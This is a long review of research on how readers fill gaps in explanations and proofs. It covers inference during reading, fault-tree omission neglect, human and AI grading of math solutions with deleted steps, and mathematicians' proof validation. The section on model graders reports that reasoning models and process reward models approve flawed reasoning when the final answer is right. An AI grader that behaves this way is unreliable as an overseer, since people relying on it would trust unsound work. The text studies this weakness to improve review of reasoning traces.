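Whether the comparison holds depends on why viewers make the error. Strickland and Keil think people package an event into a causally coherent unit as they store it, but they leave open whether the error arises while people watch or afterwards. In a follow-up, *Causality and continuity close the gaps in event representations*, people filled in the missing moment equally often in familiar and unfamiliar settings, so they did not need experience of that kind of event. *Object persistence explains event completion* proposes a simpler mechanism, in which representing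 an object as continuing to exist is enough to distort the memory. If that explanation is right, the film experiments have little to do with reasoning, because no object persists from one line of a derivation to the next.

### Constructionists and minimalists

By the early 1990s, researchers agreed that readers make some inferences but disagreed about how many they make while reading. Graesser, Singer and Trabasso (1994) set out the constructionist position in *Constructing Inferences During Narrative Text Comprehension*. They hold that readers search for meaning by trying to build a coherent model of the situation and explain what they are reading, in a way that suits their goals. In this view, readers use their knowledge of the world and may make many kinds of inference, though they do not usually make all of them.

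Gail McKoon and Roger Ratcliff argued for the minimalist position in 1992. In their view, readers with no special goal or strategy routinely make only inferences that connect neighboring statements or that rest on easily available information. These readers do not automatically work out how the whole text fits together.

Readers may retrieve information easily because they know the subject well or because of how the text presents it. An earlier report by McKoon (1991), in *Reading*, describes experiments where people answered a question about a fruit's color better after reading "the fruit that was yellow" than after reading "the yellow fruit". The position of the fact in the sentence affected how well they could retrieve it. By the same reasoning, a condition that a trace mentions only in passing may not come to a reader's mind when a later step depends on it.

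Both theories predict that a reader can supply 40 − 15 at once in the Henry example, because the problem statement contains the 15 miles, the subtraction is easy and the two lines are next to each other.

Minimalists and constructionists differ over the proof missing from the Putnam solution. Few readers will readily think of an argument about ever-smaller solutions, and the sentence claiming that there are no solutions for n ≥ 2 connects well enough with the one before it. A minimalist would expect an ordinary reader to go on without supplying anything. A constructionist would expect a reader who wants to understand the result to ask why there are no other solutions. She might then work out the proof and credit it to the model, or she might realize that the reason is missing from the trace.

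A similar difference appears when two parts of a long trace contradict each other. Suppose a model assumes on the first page that a quantity is positive and on the tenth uses a result that requires it to be negative. If each page reads smoothly, a minimalist would expect a reader without a special goal to miss the conflict unless the first page came easily to mind. A constructionist would think her more likely to notice it because, on this view, she is trying to make the whole text cohere.

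Singer, Graesser and Trabasso (1994), in *Minimal or Global Inference during Reading*, criticized the minimalist position. *Minimalism versus constructionism* calls the choice between the two positions a false dichotomy, because connecting even neighboring sentences often requires a model of the situation. It adds that readers who lack the necessary knowledge do not make the connection while reading. McKoon and Ratcliff never denied that people infer more when they have a reason to. Reviewers have a reason, so this dispute matters most for people who skim a trace on the way to the answer.

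### When the subject is unfamiliar

The experiments that most resemble trace review used short explanatory texts that left out a premise. Noordman, Vonk and colleagues describe one about spray cans in *Causal Inferences and World Knowledge*. Participants read that chlorine compounds work well as propellants "because they react with almost no other substance". This reasoning requires the premise that a propellant must not react with the product in the can. Some participants read a version that stated this premise just beforehand, and others read one without it. The researchers had checked that readers were unfamiliar with causal relations like this one.

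If readers of the incomplete version supplied the premise as they read, they should have taken longer to read the "because" sentence. They took 3,921 milliseconds on average, compared with 3,807 for readers who had seen the premise, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants then judged whether a statement of the premise was true. Those who had not seen the premise earlier took significantly longer, at 2,955 milliseconds compared with 2,657. Noordman and colleagues conclude that readers of the incomplete text worked out the premise only when the question required it. This result supports the earlier concern about questioning reviewers after they read.

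A follow-up replaced the premise with its opposite. The text now said that propellants must combine with the product, then presented it as an advantage that chlorine compounds react with almost nothing. Of the participants asked to check the texts for improvements, 76% missed the contradiction, as did 45% of those warned of a possible inconsistency and told to correct it. Some may have forgotten the earlier sentence, but the result, like the reading times, suggests that many people accepted "because" without working out what would make it true.

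These readers did not supply the missing premise, so they could not have credited it to the author. A reviewer who read a trace the same way would approve an argument without supplying what it left out, and might feel that she had understood it.

The reader's goal made a large difference. Participants who were asked "How do spray cans work?" before they began took 5,411 milliseconds to read the "because" sentence without the premise and 4,700 with it, which suggests that they were now working out the missing premise. A question about another part of the text had no such effect. Participants who had to judge whether each sentence was consistent with what came before also took longer without the premise (6,093 milliseconds against 5,478). A reviewer who questions every line of a trace is in a similar position, but one who reads for a general idea of what the model did may not be.

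With familiar material, readers made the connection without a special task. In a story about a girl looking for a room to rent, they read that the room was large but that she could not make music in it. They spent 1,536 milliseconds on the part about music when no earlier sentence had mentioned her wish to make music, and 1,473 when one had. This 63-millisecond difference was small but significant, and afterwards both groups were about equally quick to confirm that she wanted to make music.

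Noordman and colleagues also compared experts and non-experts in economics on the same economics texts. The non-experts knew the concepts but did not infer the causal relations while reading. The experts did, even where the text lacked the word "because".

McNamara and her co-authors found a related effect on learning in *Are Good Texts Always Better?* (1996). They gave students versions of a text about heart disease that differed in how fully they explained the connections between ideas. Students who knew little about the subject learned more from the fuller version. Those who knew more did better on some tests of deeper understanding, such as inference or problem-solving questions, after reading a version with gaps. The researchers proposed that the gaps made these students use their own knowledge, whereas the fuller text let them read passively.

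That helps someone studying medicine, but the same mental activity can make an incomplete argument seem complete to someone reviewing a trace. Experts may therefore be more likely than novices to fill in a missing step, and novices more likely to pass over it. Expertise also helps a reviewer notice that a step is missing, or that the only premise that would complete the argument is false, so this doesn't mean experts are worse reviewers. No study here compared how often experts and novices credited their own inferences to the author.

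### Two meanings of closure

People sometimes call filling gaps "closure", but psychologists use this word for two different things. In Gestalt psychology, which studies how people perceive organized wholes, closure is the tendency to see an incomplete figure as complete. For example, a ring with a small break still looks like a circle. A related effect, amodal completion, makes a partly hidden object look whole, and Strickland and Keil suggest that their film effect could be the temporal equivalent.

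Perceptual closure, such as seeing a broken ring as a circle, does not show that readers insert reasoning steps. The visible part of a ring largely determines how to complete it, but an argument may have several possible missing premises, and choosing among them takes knowledge of the subject. People can also usually point to the break in the ring, whereas a reviewer who has filled in a step may not know that anything is missing.

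The second meaning concerns motivation. The psychologists Kruglanski and Webster use "need for cognitive closure" to mean a desire for a definite answer and a dislike of uncertainty. In *Motivated Closing of the Mind* (1996), they argue that this need varies between people and situations, and that time pressure, for instance, can increase it. It leads people to seize on an early answer and hold on to it.

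A reviewer with a long queue of traces might well have a strong need for closure. She could satisfy it by accepting 25 as soon as it looked right, without supplying any subtraction, or by rejecting the solution as incomplete, since either gives her a definite answer. The need for closure may affect when she stops thinking, but it does not determine whether she adds a step or whether she attributes that step to the trace or to herself. To establish either, an experimenter would need evidence of what she believed the trace contained.

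### From stories and films to traces

Most of the people in these experiments were reading or watching in order to understand. Nobody asked Haviland and Clark's participants to verify that there was beer in the car, and those who inferred it had read the sentences correctly. *Attentional Competition and Semantic Integration in Low- and High-Span Readers* describes a task in which people reproduce a text exactly. Some researchers classify any inferences people add as errors, or "intrusions", but this study avoids the word because such additions are a sign that people have understood the text. When a reviewer reads a trace, the same additions could hide the fault the reviewer is looking for.

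The inferences in these experiments also tended to be true. In Strickland and Keil's videos, someone had kicked the ball, and the researchers had removed the frames that showed the kick. John presumably was using a hammer. Storytellers leave out such details because they trust readers to restore them. A model that omits a step may never have performed it, so the same habit that serves readers well with stories could mislead them about a trace.

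Participants in the recognition experiments could not look back at the text, but a reviewer can reread a short trace before giving her verdict, so memory matters less. The memory findings are more relevant when a trace runs to many pages, because she is then more likely to rely on what she remembers of the earlier parts.

Gros et al. (2024) used material closer to a technical trace. In three experiments, adults solved arithmetic word problems and then took a surprise memory test. Every problem involved a mathematical relation that the wording left unstated. Some problems concerned durations, heights or elevator floors, which encourage people to think of positions in an order. Others concerned weights, prices or collections, which encourage people to think of amounts. Solvers could infer the unstated relation only by thinking of positions in an order, so if someone's answers on the memory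 test included it, that was a clue to how they had represented the problem. In two experiments, participants recalled the problems, and in the third they tried to identify changes that the researchers had made to the sentences. The method can therefore detect a mathematical relation that the reader supplied, but participants never had to judge whether another solver's argument was complete.

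## Whether reviewers notice a deleted step

People fill in much of what a text leaves out, but few reading experiments asked them whether anything was missing. Two other lines of research come closer to what a reviewer does. In one, people estimated how much a list of causes left out. In the other, they graded short mathematical solutions, some of which were missing a step.

### A list with branches missing

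Omission neglect is the failure to notice or allow for missing information. Psychologists have studied it with fault trees, diagrams that sort the ways something can go wrong into branches. Engineers use fault trees to estimate the risks of systems too new to have a record of accidents, such as storage sites for nuclear waste. If the designer forgets a branch, the estimate may be too low, and a reader can correct it only by noticing the omission.

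In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested readers with a more familiar failure, a car that won't start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes how one group of college students saw a tree of possible causes with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". They estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Two other groups saw trees with only three of the named branches. All the students were told that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

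Students who allowed for the pruned branches would have moved those failures to "all other problems". The 93 students who saw the full tree attributed 39% of failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief, and 7.8% to that category. The 29 students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put about 46.8% there, but they put only 14%. Another 26 students, whose tree lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches, put 22.7% there, although the full-tree answers implied 61.1%. Most of the missing failures went to the branches that students could still see. In the first pruned tree, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%.

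A second study produced the same result. It also found that seeing a pruned tree, which left out some possible faults, made people think a car was less likely overall to fail to start.

The researchers then tested professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience on average. Sixteen of them saw the first pruned tree and put 21.5% under "other". Estimates from 13 other mechanics who saw the full tree implied that the figure should have been 44.1%. Slovic and his co-authors describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the deletions as laypeople, but the mechanics did a little better than that suggests. They moved about two-fifths of the missing share to "other", while students with the same tree moved about a sixth, though the groups of mechanics were very small.

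Slovic and colleagues favor availability as the explanation for these errors. People tend to judge something likely if examples come easily to mind, and a diagram brings to mind the causes it names. The categories may also be ambiguous, so that a student whose diagram has no ignition branch counts a faulty ignition switch as a battery problem. Or people may find the diagram credible and assume that its designer listed everything important.

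Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations by varying the credibility of the cover story and, separately, by watching people think of causes and sort causes into categories. Their results supported availability. Ambiguity added to the error where causes or categories were unclear, but credibility had no effect. People can therefore neglect an omission even when they don't especially trust whoever made the list.

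Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggest a different explanation, which is that people start by giving every listed category an equal share of the probability and then adjust too little for what they know. Pruning a branch therefore also removes the share it would have received. The original paper, reprinted as Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012), *Fault Trees: Sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation*, also found that a branch seemed more important when the researchers split it in two, which the same habit would explain. In Fox and Clemen's own studies, people who knew more about the subject showed less of this bias, but even top experts in decision analysis showed some.

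Recent evidence partly supports this account. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman tested 603 Americans in a replication of some related experiments from 2003. In one version of a question, people judged the chance that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities. In the other, they judged the chance that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven. Most of the original effects reappeared but were weaker, and one of the judgment questions and an experiment on choices gave no consistent support.

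Giving each branch an equal share probably can't fully explain the results of the car experiment. Someone who knew nothing about cars and divided each tree evenly would give 57% to "other" and the three pruned branches in the full seven-branch tree, but 25% to "other" in the pruned four-branch tree, a drop of 32 percentage points. The students' estimates dropped by 33 and 38 points, although they presumably knew something about cars and should have depended less on the layout.

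Fault trees differ from reasoning traces mainly in that nothing else in the tree depends on the missing branch, so a reader has to think of ignition faults unaided. In a mathematical solution, a later line usually needs the missing result, so a careful reader can notice the gap. Fault trees are therefore a better guide to how reviewers handle missing considerations, such as a risk the model never examined, than to how they handle missing inferences. They also don't show that readers fill in missing content. The students gave too little weight to what their tree lacked, but nothing suggests they believed it had contained an ignition branch.

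### Right answers with flawed reasoning

Sun and colleagues, whose study supplied the solution about Henry's bike trip, wanted to know whether graders check the reasoning or only the answer. They built the Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning dataset, which contains 1,001 solutions to mathematics problems that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. A grader who solves each problem and compares only the answers will approve every solution in it.

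The solutions have four kinds of flaw, in roughly equal numbers:

- **Missing premises.** The researchers removed a fact from the question, so the solution relies on information that the reader cannot find there.
- **Shuffled reasoning.** They put the steps in a random order, so some lines use results that appear only later.
- **Missing reasoning.** They deleted an essential step from the solution. This is the only kind that creates a gap in the sense that matters here.
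- **Circular reasoning.** They had Gemini 3 Flash write a confident solution that asserts the answer without deriving it.

For the human part of the study, the researchers recruited 195 American adults online, all with at least a high school education. Each solved three grade-school problems and graded nine solutions to other problems. Three of the nine solutions were sound, three had one of the four flaws but a right answer, and three had bad reasoning and a wrong answer. Half the participants solved first and half graded first. They earned $10, plus 10 cents for each correct response. They could use a calculator but not AI, and the researchers disabled copying and pasting to discourage cheating.

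Participants graded each solution from 0 to 3, using a written scale and six worked examples. The researchers counted a grade as correct if a sound solution received a 3 or a flawed one received anything less. This is a lenient test of whether someone found the flaw, because a participant who took a mark off a flawed solution for poor presentation would also get credit.

People solved 80.8% of the problems and graded 83.1% of the sound solutions correctly. They marked down 80.3% of the solutions with wrong answers and 74.5% of those with right answers but flawed reasoning. Sun and his co-authors report that accuracy was close to chance when the flaw was a deleted step. If the four kinds of flaw were equally common and people caught half the deleted steps, they must have caught about 83% of the other three kinds on average. That is close to the 80.3% for wrong answers, so deleted steps would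 explain why people did worse on flawed solutions with right answers.

The instructions may explain some of that difficulty. The grading scale penalized "logical leaps", but none of the six examples marked a solution down for one. One example penalized shuffled steps, and another an invented premise. Participants therefore had an example to follow for those two flaws but had to decide for themselves how large a leap was too large. Some of those who gave full marks may have noticed the leap and thought it acceptable.

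### What "close to chance" means

Participants marked down 50% of the solutions with a deleted step but only 16.9% of the sound ones, so the deletion must have affected at least some participants. If they had guessed by tossing a coin, they would have marked down about half of each kind.

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate how well people tell flawed from sound solutions from how willing they are to flag anything. It needs two numbers, the detection rate (the share of flawed solutions that people flag) and the false-alarm rate (the share of sound ones they flag by mistake). Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two on a bell curve:

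d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.169) is about −0.96. If people caught exactly half the deleted steps, d′ was about 0.96. A d′ of 0 would mean they could not tell the two kinds of solution apart. The same calculation gives higher values for the other flawed solutions.

| Solutions | Share marked down | d′, with 16.9% false alarms |
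|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer and bad reasoning | 80.3% | 1.81 |
| Right answer, all four flaws together | 74.5% | 1.62 |
| Right answer, deleted step | About 50% (assumed) | 0.96 |

The last row is an illustration, not a finding of the study. It treats "close to chance" as exactly 50% and combines many people's responses on many problems as if they came from a single reader.

It also rests on few observations. The 195 participants graded flawed solutions with right answers 585 times. If a quarter of these solutions had deleted steps, there were only about 146 such gradings, fewer than one per person. They probably covered about 15 different solutions, since the human study used 60 flawed solutions of this type. Sampling error alone could put the true detection rate between about 42% and 58%, or a d′ between roughly 0.76 and 1.16. The real uncertainty is larger, because a few unusually obvious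 or obscure deletions could have shifted the result.

By these figures, people leaned towards approving solutions with deleted steps. A reader with the same sensitivity and no such leaning would have flagged about 68% of those solutions, but also 32% of the sound ones. People didn't know in advance which flaw to expect, so they probably applied much the same standard to every solution rather than being especially lenient about gaps. That standard worked well for the other three flaws, where it produced about as many misses as false alarms, but it was too lenient for deleted steps, which are harder to see.

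The detection rate may also overstate how often participants noticed the deleted step. Some of those who marked down a solution with a deleted step would have done so anyway, because they misread a line or made their own arithmetic mistake. Suppose 16.9% of gradings would end in a lower mark for reasons like these, whatever the solution contained. The deleted step would then account for only the remaining 33 of the 50 percentage points, and participants would have noticed it about 40% of the time.

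These results don't show why participants gave full marks in the other half of the gradings. Of the six readers who might approve Henry's solution, only the one who trusts the source would also approve a wrong answer. Participants gave full marks to 19.7% of the solutions with wrong answers, so if trust and inattention were as common for deleted steps, they could explain up to about 20 of the 50 percentage points. The rest could have come from any of the other five kinds of reader. The researchers did not ask participants what the solution had contained, so the results can't be used to tell these five apart.

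The timing results do little to narrow the choice. People spent less time grading than solving, which could be because they did not usually solve each problem from scratch, or because having a worked solution in front of them helped them solve it faster. People also took longer over flawed solutions with right answers than over sound ones. They may have noticed something odd, or struggled with the long, empty sentences of the circular solutions.

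The worked examples label each solution a "student's attempt". A teacher can reasonably assume that a student did an easy subtraction in her head, so participants might have treated the same gap differently if they had known that a model wrote the solution. The problems were also short enough for participants to keep in view while grading, and gaps could be harder to find in a long trace on an unfamiliar subject.

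### Model graders and correct answers

Sun and his co-authors also gave the grading task to nine reasoning models. Claude Fable 5 did best, giving full marks to 16.6% of the flawed solutions with right answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 21.1%, DeepSeek-R1 46.3% and GPT-5 48.4%. The oldest model, OpenAI's o1, passed 74.8%. People passed 25.5%, but the comparison is not quite fair because the models also graded solutions to harder competition problems.

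All nine models solved the problems with at least 94.7% accuracy and marked down at least 97.4% of the solutions with wrong answers. They struggled only when bad reasoning led to a right answer, and every model did poorly when the flaw was a deleted step.

The researchers attribute much of this to answer confirmation bias, in which a grader works out the right answer, finds it in the solution and then treats the reasoning as sound. In one example, Jake watches a 52-hour show over five days. The shuffled solution starts by adding Thursday's 11 hours to a total for the previous three days, before explaining where that total comes from. GPT-5.4 calculated every value itself, confirmed that each one matched and gave full marks, though it described the order as "not ideal".

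Adding 1 to the final answer overturned many mistaken approvals by four open models. In a more precise test, the researchers left the solution unchanged but replaced each model's activations at the answer with those that a wrong answer had produced. This reversed between 52.2% and 85.6% of the mistaken approvals, depending on the model. In the three models with results broken down by type of flaw, it reversed 46.2%, 55% and 61.4% of the mistaken approvals of solutions with deleted steps. The rates did not differ significantly between types of flaw.

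Such reversals are weaker evidence that the models would otherwise have noticed the flaw. In one of the study's examples, GPT-oss-20B had approved an empty justification for an algebraic result that begins with 21a⁵. After the researchers substituted the activations for 22a⁵, the model rejected the solution because the coefficient was wrong. The published reasoning contains no objection to the empty justification, but the researchers' annotator labeled the response "strict rejection", the category for graders who correctly identify the flaw.

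Another test suggests that models' activations contain some information about gaps that their verdicts don't reflect. The researchers trained a probe, which is a simple classifier, to predict from a model's activations whether a solution's reasoning was valid. For solutions with deleted steps, the three models with separate results for these solutions gave the right verdict in 13.7%, 37.5% and 41.1% of cases, while their probes were right in 65.5%, 70% and 56.9%. The last figure is not far above guessing, so the evidence is uneven.

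Models trained to judge reasoning also had trouble detecting deleted steps. The researchers tested three process reward models, which developers use to check solutions step by step, and a fourth model that judges the whole solution at once. The four models flagged 18% to 49% of the deleted steps, compared with 74% to 91% of the circular solutions. The model that flagged 49% also flagged 20.7% of the sound solutions, which gives it a d′ of about 0.79, a little below the illustrative figure for people.

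Sun and his co-authors suggest two reasons why a step-checker may miss a deleted step. First, each remaining line may still be correct individually, so a model that gives too little weight to the earlier lines will find nothing wrong. Second, the training data may reward gaps. To save human labor, developers often grade a partial solution by having a model continue it many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. A strong model can work around a missing step and still reach the answer, so the partial solution gets a high score. If this explanation is right, the step-checker learns to approve gaps because another model kept filling them in.

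No one has yet swapped the answers for human graders in this way. People marked down solutions with wrong answers much more often than solutions with deleted steps, but the wrong-answer solutions contained different mistakes, which may have been easier to see. The study is therefore evidence of answer confirmation bias in models, but it doesn't show that this bias explains the human errors.

### The case for human vigilance

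The researchers draw a favorable conclusion about people, based on the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's argument that humans evolved to be vigilant against misleading reasons. A person who accepts every argument is easy to exploit, so people have grounds to examine others' arguments closely. Models trained mainly to reach correct answers have no comparable incentive.

Several results fit this view. People were only 6.3 percentage points worse at grading flawed solutions than at solving problems, whereas the largest gap for a model was 73 points. People outscored most of the models on the flawed solutions, despite being much worse at mathematics. They also found grading quicker than solving, while the models wrote more when grading flawed solutions than when solving the problems. People did not approve every solution that ended in the right number. If the rough estimate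 above is right, they caught about five in six of the flaws other than deleted steps.

However, the 6.3-point gap between solving (80.8%) and grading (74.5%) doesn't mean that people are nearly as good at grading as at solving. Guessing almost never solves a problem, but a person who marks down solutions at random half the time will get half the grades right. The average also doesn't show how often reviewers notice a deleted step, the flaw that matters most for whether they fill in missing reasoning. Vigilance may work best when the page contains something suspicious, such as an invented law or an unexplained number. A deleted step leaves only true statements, so a reader who is looking for a false one will not find it.

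The participants also had reasons to read carefully that many readers of chains of thought lack. The researchers told them to grade the reasoning, showed them examples of bad solutions and paid them for accuracy. Someone who reads a chain of thought to decide whether to rely on an answer has no such instructions and might miss more.

### Completeness ratings of code traces

One study, *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (Xue, Uddin and Wang, 2025), did ask people to judge whether models' own reasoning was complete. The researchers collected 600 traces, containing 3,772 steps, from six models on 100 programming tasks. The models included DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all now old. The researchers found raw traces too long and difficult to evaluate, so they told the models to organize their reasoning into numbered steps.

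The readers were 21 graduate students with computer science backgrounds. After about ten minutes of training, each worked through ten tasks. Three students rated each trace. To judge completeness, a student listed the requirements in the task description, then marked whether the trace addressed each one. The score was the share of requirements addressed. Students also noted edge cases (unusual inputs) that the trace did not consider.

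In one example, the task was to load some data, double all the numbers in it, including those inside longer pieces of text, and return a table. The model's steps covered ordinary numbers and text that consisted entirely of a number, but not numbers mixed with other text. A reader who listed the task's requirements before reading the steps would see that one was missing. A reader without the list could miss the gap, because every step in the plan is sensible.

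The study found completeness problems in 44.5% of the traces, more than any other type of problem. Missing edge cases were the most common completeness problem. Some others were hard to overlook, such as traces that stopped mid-sentence. On hard tasks, less complete traces were somewhat more likely to accompany code that failed (correlation −0.219). The correlation was only −0.096 on the other tasks.

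The students agreed fairly well. The reliability of their completeness scores was 0.863, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.934 for logical consistency and 0.926 for efficiency. But 0.863 is the reliability of three readers' average score. The standard conversion formula puts the reliability of a single reader at about 0.68, which is moderate. A developer who asks one colleague to check a trace can therefore expect a less dependable judgment than the average of three readers would give.

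The students' agreement also doesn't show that they were accurate. If all three mentally filled in the same obvious step and took it as part of the trace, they would agree perfectly and all be wrong. The study shows that people who work from a list of requirements report many omissions. It can't provide a detection rate, because Xue and colleagues did not delete any steps on purpose and so there is no record of what the students should have found.

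Its measure of completeness also tracks missing requirements rather than missing steps, and a trace can address every requirement and still jump from one step to the next without justification. The researchers classified such jumps as "logic gaps", a subtype of logical problems, and all logical problems together appeared in only 7.5% of the traces. The models may rarely have skipped an inference, or the students may have filled in the missing connections themselves, since they had a list to help them find missing requirements but nothing similar for missing inferences.

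## How mathematicians treat gaps in proofs

Untrained graders missed about half of the deleted steps in short solutions, so it is natural to ask whether experts would do better. Mathematicians are the best-studied case of people who read in order to check reasoning. Much of the research on them uses one short argument that an undergraduate submitted for a take-home test. The theorem is that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n, where n is a positive whole number. Without its repetitions, the proof runs as follows:

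1. n² = 3x for some whole number x.
2. So n · n = 3x.
3. So 3 divides n.

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, call this argument "The Gap" because nothing in the first two lines explains the third. The lines would read just as smoothly with 4 in place of 3, but the conclusion would be false, since 4 divides 2² and does not divide 2. The proof omits the reason the conclusion holds for 3, which is that 3 is prime and a prime that divides a product must divide at least one of its factors.

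### Why proofs leave steps out

A proof that stated every logical step would be impractically long, so mathematicians leave many steps to the reader. Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, cite Yehuda Rav's view that filling these gaps is one of a reader's main responsibilities. The paper calls the justification for moving from earlier lines to the next one a warrant. A reader has to decide whether a line needs a warrant, work out which one the author had in mind, and check that it is sound.

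Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, watched eight research mathematicians decide whether an omission in a proof was acceptable. All eight saw that a theorem about primes would fill the gap. Two then called the proof valid, five called it invalid and one would not give a verdict. They agreed on the mathematics, but Weber had told them that the proof came from a student in an introductory course, and they did not know whether the course had already covered the theorem. One reasoned that it would be silly to set this exercise for students who knew the theorem, so the student could not have been allowed to use it. The mathematician who gave no verdict told Weber, "if you gave me this proof, I would say it was fine".

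So a proof can leave out a step only if the step is true and the intended readers already accept it. Who wrote the proof also matters. Six of the eight mathematicians said they would check a student's proof differently from a mathematician's. Four said they were more inclined to assume a doubtful claim was wrong if a student had written it. One explained that the steps in a colleague's proof are probably correct, and the reader's job is to work hard to justify them. Another said that giving every student the same benefit of the doubt would mean never finishing the grading.

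### Students and experts on the same proofs

Selden and Selden gave The Gap and three other arguments for the same theorem to eight undergraduates. On first reading, 15 of the 32 verdicts were correct, 8 were wrong and 9 were "unsure". The researchers describe this as no better than chance, which slightly understates the students' performance, since 15 of the 23 firm verdicts were right. By the end of the interview, 26 of the 32 were correct. The interviewer, who was also the students' instructor, had asked them questions throughout and no longer accepted "unsure", so the improvement does not show how well the students would have done on a second reading without help.

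These students found The Gap easier to judge than an argument that assumed its own conclusion. Four rejected The Gap at first and only one accepted it, whereas four accepted the other argument. One student followed The Gap as far as n · n = 3x, tried to write out why the last step held, and doubted the proof because she could not.

Inglis and Alcock used the same four arguments and two others with 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates at Loughborough University.

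| Argument | Mathematicians who rejected it | Undergraduates who rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Several false steps | 12 of 12 | 9 of 18 |
| Assumes its conclusion | 12 of 12 | 7 of 18 |
| One false claim about primes | 12 of 12 | 10 of 18 |
| The Gap | 7 of 12 | 14 of 18 |
| Calculus proof with unstated assumptions | 6 of 12 | 7 of 18 |
| Proof that Selden and Selden consider valid | 5 of 12 | 7 of 18 |

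The mathematicians caught all the clear mistakes, but the undergraduates rejected The Gap at a higher rate than they did. That difference is not statistically significant, and a student may reject a proof simply because it is confusing. Still, a mathematician can supply the missing fact about primes at a glance, while a student who can't supply it gets stuck there. Being able to fill in a missing step this easily would also explain why ordinary adults, who can all subtract 15 from 40, did so poorly on solutions with a deleted step.

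### What experts do between the lines

Inglis and Alcock recorded where their participants looked. The undergraduates spent 55% of their reading time on formulas, compared with 45% for the mathematicians, who spent more of theirs on the words that express the logic. The mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines more often, about 79 times per proof compared with 53 for the undergraduates. Most of the extra movements went back and forth between neighboring lines, where a reader would look for an unstated warrant.

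To test that interpretation, the researchers sorted the line-to-line transitions in the proof containing the false claim about primes into six that needed a warrant and two that did not. A definition, for instance, can appear anywhere without justification. They counted how often readers looked from a line back to the previous one and then returned. Mathematicians did this 14.9 more times where a warrant was needed than where it wasn't, and undergraduates 5.0 more times.

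This evidence is suggestive but not strong. It comes from one proof, and the result barely reached statistical significance (p = .046). The counts also appear to be totals, not averages per transition. If so, readers who looked back more often throughout the proof would show a larger difference simply because more of the transitions needed warrants. Eye movements also don't show whether readers found a warrant or whom they credited with it.

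Weber's participants thought aloud, so his study shows more about their reasons for accepting claims. Of the 225 claims that could be judged valid or invalid, they accepted 122 immediately and without comment, rejected 20 and could not decide about 6. They hesitated over each of the other 77, then found a reason to accept it. Only 15 of those reasons proved the missing step. Another 33 were informal arguments and 19 rested on examples. One mathematician read that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 8 if a is even, and accepted this after working out that 3² + 1 is 10.

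The claim is true, and an expert may well see how to turn a quick check into a proof. But the proof's author presumably had something other than a single example in mind. These readers satisfied themselves that a step was sound without working out the author's reason for it.

At least one mathematician did credit the author with the missing reasoning. While reading The Gap, this participant said, "I suppose they're using something like", and sketched the argument from 3 being prime. The participant accepted the proof but complained that the student should have stated that argument. This is close to filling in as defined earlier, although the "I suppose" and the complaint show that the reader knew the step was absent. The 122 claims that participants did not comment on are harder to interpret. Participants may have supplied a warrant too quickly to mention it, or may not have looked for one.

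### The dispute over skimming

Several mathematicians in Weber's study said that they first read through a proof for the overall picture, then go back for the details. Reading this way could make a gap easier to fill, because they would know what each step was leading to before they checked it. Inglis and Alcock found no sign of such a first pass. On average, the mathematicians in their study had used half their reading time before they first looked at the last line. One said afterwards that she would typically scan a proof before reading it line by line, but her eye movements did not show this.

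Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos challenged this analysis in 2013. They argued that averaging over several proofs hides variation, since a person may skim some proofs and not others. From individual readings, they concluded that half of the mathematicians had read through the calculus proof once within the first 30% of the time they spent on it.

Inglis and Alcock objected in their reply, *Skimming*, that a single early glance at the last line is often noise, such as a blink or a head movement. One mathematician's eyes landed there after 0.6% of the reading time but did not return until 51%, and in between the mathematician read the proof more or less in order. Such noise can only make first glances earlier, so it would exaggerate skimming. From the full recordings, Inglis and Alcock estimated that the fastest initial read-through of that proof took around 30% of the reading time, which is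 slow for a skim.

Both sides accepted that longer proofs might be different. Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, therefore asked ten mathematicians to read research papers of their own choosing, of 4 to 53 pages, as if preparing a short published review. None reached the last third of the paper in the first third of the session. In an earlier survey, 92% of mathematicians had agreed that they often skim a journal proof before reading it closely. The researchers allow that mathematicians may use "skim" to mean a slower kind of reading, so a whole session of up to an hour might count as a skim. The ten were reading to understand the papers rather than to check them, but Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, found negligible differences in reading behavior between the two tasks.

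The evidence favors Inglis and Alcock on readers' eye movements. It also gives researchers who study reviewers of traces a reason not to rely on the reviewers' own descriptions of how they check. Selden and Selden's students gave first verdicts that were mostly wrong or unsure, yet they later described in detail how they went step by step and made sure that everything was supported.

### Is a gap an objective fact?

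Selden and Selden wrote that mathematicians agree to a remarkable degree about which arguments are proofs, but they had not tested this. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians about one purported proof in undergraduate calculus and found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

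Some of the people who accepted the proof may have overlooked a problem that others noticed, or they may all have seen the same thing and applied different standards. The confidence ratings fit either explanation, since a reader who has found a definite objection has reason to be confident. For The Gap, Weber's interviews favor different standards, because all eight participants had seen what was missing. One mathematician in the eye-tracking study similarly called the calculus proof there "probably valid" but worried about its hidden assumptions.

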